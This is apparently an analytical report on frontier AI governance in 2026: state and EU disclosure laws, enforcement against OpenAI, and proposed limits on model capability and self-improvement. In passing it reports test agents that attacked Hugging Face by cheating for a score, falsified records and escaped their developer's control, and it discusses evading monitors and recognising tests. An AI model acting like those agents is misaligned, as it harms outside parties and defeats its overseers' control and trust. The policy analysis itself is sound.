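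The NSA had a different advantage, which gave even a polite request some weight. If a lab ignored the request and then leaked a way to break widely used encryption, it would face terrible publicity, and perhaps lawsuits in which the request would be evidence against it. Labs would rather restrict access than do nothing because a leak would hurt them most.

Officials can also threaten legislation, but the threat has to be believable, and it wasn't very believable when the companies signed the accord. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*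 (Robles, 2026). A government that has ruled out a law has little to bargain with, which probably helps explain why the accord commits the companies to so little.

The threat became more believable after the Democrats won in November, although Trump could still veto a law. That may have encouraged Anthropic to delay training later that month, because a lab gains more from moving early when it expects a rule than when the president has just promised not to write one.

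### Why the direction depends on who governs

All three requests came from the same administration. The White House wanted the labs to press ahead while policing themselves, the NSA wanted them to halt one kind of research, and the Pentagon wanted a model without its maker's restrictions. Each request suited the body that made it. Trump sees American leadership in AI as part of his legacy, intelligence agencies value secrecy, and armed forces dislike suppliers who set conditions. Only the weakest of the three requests was mainly about safety from advanced AI.

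A different government might use the same tools to slow the labs down. For example, it could refuse to buy from any company without outside evaluators, which would give the accord's third layer some force without a new law. But the next government could drop that condition just as easily. A lab that expects this has a reason to make temporary changes rather than expensive permanent ones.

Statutes also depend on who governs, but they are harder to reverse than informal pressure and usually apply to every company alike. They can also restrain officials. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because procurement law and the Constitution limit what the government may do to a supplier. A company would find it much harder to challenge a friendly request or a withdrawn invitation in court.

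Binding limits would not remove the problem. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Warner's bill would have put its safety board in the same department. A board with power over every frontier model could go easy on a president's allies or punish a company he disliked, and the Pentagon dispute gives grounds for that worry. Cruz may have had other reasons for blocking the bill, but as his demand for independent judges suggests, any system of prior approval would need to protect the approver from the White House as well as from the labs.

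## Laws that already bind frontier developers

While the White House relied on pledges, California, New York and the European Union passed laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws mostly require labs to disclose information and follow their own safety procedures. The European law also lets a regulator take a model off the market, but no lab in the United States or Europe needs government permission to train one.

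### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of such models face the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

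A developer of that size must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must also cover safeguards and the risks of internal use, but the company chooses the thresholds. By the time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. A late report like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the law covered the model.

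New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives labs less time than California does to report incidents, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad power to write further rules. The duties could therefore grow without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a similar law.

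The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the EU threshold, which may be before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

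A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to develop, release or use a model only if it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
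|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500m revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report at each release | Same | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
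| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | The Commission's AI Office |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

### Whether an authority could stop a lab

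| Type of duty | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Frameworks, release reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Notice of large models, technical documents, incident reports, training-data summary |
| Required process | Follow the company's own framework and review it every year | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
| Limit on training or deployment | None set by the state | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

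SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty after a violation. The RAISE Act doesn't let New York block a model either.

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a limit that a company has set for itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model because the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches that level. If the company had continued without them, it would have risked a penalty under SB 53 as well as bad publicity.

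The company can also rewrite its framework without official approval, although SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Or it can leave its most demanding promises out of the framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so breaking a promise in that policy would not automatically break the law. The attorney general could still act if Anthropic made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

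Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also demand changes to a model if an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. These powers can affect a release, but usually after it has happened. They constrain research much less, because the Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. A provider must manage a released model's risks throughout the model's life, but it's unclear how far the Act covers models that a lab only uses internally.

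### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger California's incident reporting rule, although it seems like the kind of event such rules are designed for. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI could therefore have kept quiet about it without breaking the rule.

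According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois use the same four definitions of a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

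Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's test probably didn't count as designed to provoke the attack, because it was meant to measure hacking inside a closed environment. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They also doubted that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

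The evidence of deception became stronger two weeks after the hearing, when the state had already given its view and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified records. This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a company often has to investigate an incident before anyone can tell whether the law requires a report. They propose that labs report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt.

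The state would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Those details would not have explained why OpenAI missed the warning in May.

### Enforcement so far

The earliest public dispute over SB 53 concerned a company's compliance with its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework, according to Nolan. A company that writes its own rules has an advantage in arguing about what they mean. The attorney general doesn't appear to have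 sued over the release.

After the Hugging Face attack, officials relied mainly on older laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The coalition had no court order, but said the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. Duball describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

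California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws as the basis for the suit, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that, in response, OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

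California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its unsafe testing. If the state succeeds, a judge will restrict research inside a lab, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official do. But the state must first prove its case, and the court may well decide that better safeguards are enough. Unlike a statute, the order would not cover OpenAI's competitors.

The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, its subpoenas had produced less useful evidence by the time it filed the complaint than METR and Redwood's voluntary investigation had. But a court can force OpenAI to answer the questions about its own failures that METR and Redwood agreed to leave out, though this may take a long time.

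Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and impose fines. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice, and says they will continue and may intensify. The Office doesn't appear to have fined a developer under the rules for general-purpose models yet. Private talks may fix problems sooner than a formal case would, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

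### How disclosure law changes the pressure on a lab

Disclosure laws mainly raise p, the term in the formula for a lab's decision that represents the chance that outsiders learn of a dangerous step in time. Critics no longer have to persuade a lab to publish its test results, so they can focus on what the results show. They can also compare a new framework with the old one and read the company's reasons for any weakening. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes these documents more credible than a press release.

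SB 53 does much less to inform the public about internal use. Labs must send the state a summary of the risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are all exempt from public-records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials may redact trade secrets even from the incident reports they share with legislators. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will summarize incidents annually without naming the companies, so customers and recruits will not learn from these summaries which labs to avoid.

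Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not count as safety staff under SB 53, though an older state law still protects employees who report legal violations.

The penalties barely change a large lab's incentives. In the earlier example, a lab stood to gain $2bn from a risky step. SB 53 caps fines at $1m per violation, so the state would have to prove about 2,000 violations to cancel that gain. A European fine could matter more, since the maximum for a company with €50bn in turnover is €1.5bn. But with a one-in-four chance of detection and proof, the expected cost of that fine would be €375m.

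California's law therefore depends on how other people react. Advocates at Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that compliance would have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. All three are also channels of public pressure. SB 53 gives critics better evidence and a possible legal case, but the state has no routine way to find out whether a lab is breaking its framework. Because the frameworks are legally enforceable, companies also have another reason to keep them vague.

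### The case against relying on law

Laws take years to take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later but left the rules for frontier models unchanged. Older laws can sometimes apply in the meantime, as in California's suit against OpenAI, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

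Lobbying can also remove the strongest parts of a bill. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53, its successor, has none of these requirements. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 itself became weaker after industry lobbying.

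New York, like California, began with a limit on deployment and ended with disclosure requirements. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30m for repeat violations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, removing the prohibition and cutting the maximum fine to $3m.

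Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. The bill's ban on release wouldn't have helped, because the main model was never for sale, but its mandatory audits might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a modest law is easier to pass and strengthen later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

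A regulator may also lack the staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. More money would help, but the Office has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. This shows how easily expertise moves between the labs and the people who advise on regulating them, though it doesn't show bias in the guide.

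David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture became more relevant when OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connects its request to the Hugging Face attack. But SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts most smaller competitors from the main duties, and OpenAI would have to report more. Some rivals still object to disclosure. xAI, for example, sued California over a separate law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

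Federal law could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, and PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. Supporters of a single national rule argue that labs shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different legislatures. That problem is fairly small for now, since New York copied much of California's law and SB 53 lets labs meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. The greater danger for safety is a federal law that requires only disclosure and bars states from going further.

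State laws are also hard to enforce against developers in other countries, and Wiener points out that many freely downloadable models come from overseas. The EU partly addresses this by regulating access to its market, so American and Chinese companies must comply if they want European customers. A developer that doesn't need those customers can ignore the rules, and a model it has published can still spread. But public pressure from American newspapers and recruits has even less influence over a lab in China.

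### Whether public pressure produced the laws

Public pressure helped turn the labs' voluntary frameworks into disclosure laws. SB 53's findings cite insufficient reporting by some developers as a reason for the law. Pressure from opponents of regulation was more effective at defeating limits. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns hypothetical, and he vetoed it. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they didn't regret opposing the bill.

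The attack made legislators far more interested in binding rules, but it had not led to a federal statute by early December. One senator had blocked the bill for a national AI safety board. Barmann notes that a comprehensive bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. But Transformer found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats may have won mainly for other reasons, in which case the result doesn't show that voters demanded limits on frontier research.

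The campaign was mostly about more familiar harms. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the issues candidates raised. Congress could respond to all of these without restricting training runs. A stronger bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

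## Proposals for a capability limit and a limit on self-improvement

No law in the United States or Europe limits the capability of the models that labs may train, or how soon a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. In November 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules for both. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked labs to agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would make labs wait before using a new model to improve its successors.

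Whoever writes such a rule has to decide what to measure, where to set the limit, who checks compliance, and what happens to a lab that breaks it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would actually involve. He expects politicians to want a slowdown before long, and he thinks they will choose a crude method, such as shutting down a lab or two, if nobody has worked out a careful one by then.

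### OpenAI's perplexity limit

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. For each token, testers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. They average these logarithms over the N tokens in the text and reverse the sign:

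log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each actual token)

The result is also the model's pretraining loss if testers measure it before any later training. A perfect predictor would score 0. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on the company's own code. The table converts them into the probability that a model typically gave the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links it to |
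|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and he warns that labs may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. The window is fairly close, since the step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

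Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, only that labs should stop there until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. Somebody would have to decide whether a new monitor was good enough, and a lab waiting to resume training would have a strong reason to say yes.

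Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power, which current laws use to decide which models to cover. Labs keep learning to train better models with less of it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is below California's threshold. A limit based on perplexity would depend on how capable a model is, however little computing power the lab used to train it.

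### Why labs' scores are hard to compare

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's score per token. Shorter tokens are easier to guess because each contains less of the text. The numbers below are invented to show how misleading this can be.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
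| Log-perplexity per token | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Characters per token | 4 | 3 |
| Log-perplexity per character | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Total for a 1,200-character file | 300 × 0.76 = 228 | 400 × 0.60 = 240 |

Lab B has the lower score per token but the worse model, because it predicts the whole file less well. A limit of 0.70 per token would require Lab B to stop but allow Lab A to continue.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, and several OpenAI employees quickly told critics that the adjustment was easy. Agreeing on the test text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast the labs' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. A common test would need text that no lab had trained on, so an outside body would probably have to write or collect it and keep it secret.

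A lab could also make its model's perplexity score worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". The model would be bad at predicting ordinary text but almost as useful. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other measures, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its results. An inspector who saw only the final score could miss such sabotage, so they would also need to know how the lab had trained the model.

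### What a pretraining limit leaves out

Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, but labs then improve the model through reinforcement learning. Kaplan shows how much this matters by comparing OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
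| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their index rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A perplexity limit would have done little to restrain OpenAI in those years.

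Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly support this worry, since they were trying to earn a good score by cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that labs could also keep looking for better training methods while they waited. Once the limit rose, they could use them all at once.

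In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under the limit. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had similar perplexity. Their scores on a standard capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading labs, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and labs with no other way to improve their models might put far more effort into reinforcement learning than they do now.

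Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect. Few of the critics want to discard perplexity entirely. Larsen and colleagues studied a simple version of the limit, in which labs would not train a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged it good but weaker than other ways of pacing. Kaplan wants several measures, including how much AI speeds up AI research and how well models can evade monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports related internal figures, including how the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work, and proposes that outside evaluators verify them.

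### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarizes its five parts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by the government or by organisations it licenses |
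| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help improve future ones |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security |

Under the testing principle, the government could block a commercial release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power goes well beyond current American law. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks well.

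Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would prevent a weak federal statute from cancelling stronger state rules, although companies would still face different requirements in different states.

### The speed limit on self-improvement

Labs have used AI to help build AI for years, for example to write code that filters training data. Amodei does not object to this, but he wants to stop "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Since there is no obvious point at which ordinary assistance becomes dangerous, he proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the delay substantially.

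An enforcer could easily check whether 60 days had passed, but would first have to decide whether a new model was significantly better than the last one. A lab that improved its model a little every week might never trigger the rule. Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assumed that every small improvement would trigger it, so a looser rule would gain less time.

The enforcer would also have to separate capability research from other work. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version allows safety and security work during the wait. That exception is sensible, but a lab could ask a new model to find security flaws in its training software and get faster software as well. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the same problem in defining which uses of computing a law should restrict. They note that the simplest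 definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one, partly so that labs can use the remaining computing for safety. They would still rather restrict some harmless work than let capability research through.

Embedded evaluators could read a lab's records of what each model had worked on to check whether the lab was obeying the speed limit. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators with bank supervisors, who get results because serious government penalties stand behind them. Amodei's November outline would give the government power to block models, which partly answers the objection. The government would still need skilled people to use that power in time. Leicht warns that if AI systems build new generations quickly, even evaluators inside a lab may struggle to tell whether the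 work is safe.

Amodei's description of the waiting period includes no penalty for breaking it. A fine of $1m, the maximum for a violation under California's law, would mean little to a lab that had gained two months on its rivals. Even a very large fine would leave the lab with the improved successor. The blocking power could allow the government to stop the lab from using any model it had built during the waiting period, which might deter cheating better than a fine.

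The waiting period also differs from prior approval. Once it ends, the lab may go ahead without convincing anyone that the model is safe, unless the agency has extended the wait. The fifth principle is closer to prior approval, because a lab that reached a capability threshold would have to stop until its safeguards improved.

### OpenAI's other proposal

*People must remain in control of the future*, the essay by Altman and Brockman, proposes something close to that fifth principle. OpenAI would require a developer to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The essay mentions perplexity as a way to measure progress, but the limits it proposes on superintelligence relative to people would be much harder to measure than a model's skill at predicting code.

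Amodei's proposal is more useful to a legislator than OpenAI's principle, because it identifies decisions a government could make and would give the government power to enforce them. OpenAI's principle doesn't specify who would judge a company's demonstration. If companies judged their own demonstrations, the principle would resemble the safety frameworks that labs already have. Altman has presented shared limits as a way to build on the White House accord. That would probably be quicker than passing a law, but companies would face no penalty for breaking the limits.

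### Antitrust and constitutional law

Labs that agree among themselves to limit their models' capabilities may break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. If labs jointly promised not to train a model below a certain perplexity, they would be agreeing not to offer customers a better product.

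They could argue that the agreement protected the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that the society could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Antitrust law still leaves labs some options. A lab can set its own limit without consulting its rivals, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. Labs can usually lobby together for a statute, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing. Congress could remove most of the risk by exempting a specific safety agreement from antitrust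 law. It could also impose the limit itself, and then the labs would not need an agreement.

A statute would raise constitutional questions instead. xAI sued California over a law that only requires disclosure, so a lab might well challenge a limit on its research. It could invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

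A lab could build on those cases by arguing that training a model is also a way of creating information. The government would reply that it was regulating what a powerful machine does, not what anybody says. Courts have rarely had to choose between these arguments, but Amodei's waiting period looks easier to defend than a ban on publishing research, because a lab's scientists could still write and say what they liked during it.

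A lab might also demand compensation for being unable to use a model that cost billions of dollars. It would probably struggle to win on the length of the delay alone, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Vague wording could be a greater weakness, since a company is entitled to know what the law forbids. Congress would need to define "significantly greater capabilities" or give an agency clear authority to do so.

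### Developers in China

An American law would not slow a lab in China. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed fully automated research by two months, American labs would lose between a sixth and a third of that lead. Later milestones could be delayed by up to five months, on Lifland's estimate, which would leave only one month of a six-month lead.

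Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But export controls don't stop theft. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman warns that American labs would keep discovering better training methods under a limit on capabilities, and that the United States would probably abandon the limit if China stole those methods.

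Lifland and his colleagues want a slowdown far longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan depends on each country being able to check the other's secret research, which is much harder than putting evaluators in a cooperative American lab.

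### Opponents of any slowdown, and supporters of a full halt

Some people reject a limit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed pacing in September when other technology executives endorsed it, and he has a commercial interest in labs' demand for chips. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. Leicht thinks even people who want fast progress should consider pacing, because a government frightened by events might otherwise take control of the industry.

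Davidmanheim wants to stop all training until there are agreed rules. He argues that this is the right place to start when the danger is large and nobody knows how to measure it. A full stop would also avoid several problems of definition, since an inspector would not have to compare perplexity scores or decide which work counted as safety research. But it would hurt the labs far more than a delay would, so they would have a much stronger incentive to cheat.

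Amodei rejects a halt because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead. Leicht objects that the United States might later have to resume from a worse position. Stein-Perlman points out that a halt and Pachocki's limit share a problem: nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to start again. He would rather limit the computing power labs use for AI research, which could slow progress without requiring anyone to prove that a particular model is safe.

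### The same limit as a pledge, a contract or a statute

Suppose a lab must wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one. A pledge, a contract and a statute could all state this rule in the same words, but the lab would have very different ways to get out of it.

| | Pledge | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The lab that makes it | The parties that sign it | Every developer it covers |
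| Who can act on a breach | Critics, customers and staff | Another party to the contract | A regulator or prosecutor |
| How a lab can escape | Announce a new policy | Get the other party's consent, or pay damages | Persuade legislators to change the law, or win in court |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Anthropic could also shorten it, and nobody could prevent that, just as nobody could stop the company from dropping its older promise to pause.

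A contract would make it harder for a lab to change course, but only as long as the other party wanted to enforce it. The government could buy AI services only from labs that agreed to the wait and let inspectors check. This would avoid the antitrust problem of a contract between rivals, but a lab that didn't need government customers could refuse to sign. The government could also waive the condition whenever it wanted faster progress. If it did sue, a court might award only money, and it would be hard to put a price on a slightly higher risk of catastrophe.

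A statute could impose the waiting period on every American frontier developer and give inspectors a right of entry that no company could withdraw. Amodei's speed limit is closer to ready for legislation than Pachocki's perplexity limit. Congress could write a number of days into law now and let an agency define which models it covers. To enforce a perplexity limit, an agency would first need a common test, a threshold, and a way to tell when labs understood their models well enough to exceed the threshold.

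## The proposal to make almost all frontier research public

Amodei's and Pachocki's proposals would both leave a fairly small group of inspectors to judge what happens inside a lab. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed letting almost anyone inspect the research. The scenario, subtitled Plan A, describes the future the group wants, in which American and Chinese cooperation delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under a policy called total research transparency, every frontier AI project would publish nearly all its algorithms, code and documentation, and outsiders could run experiments on models still in training.

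### How the research would become public

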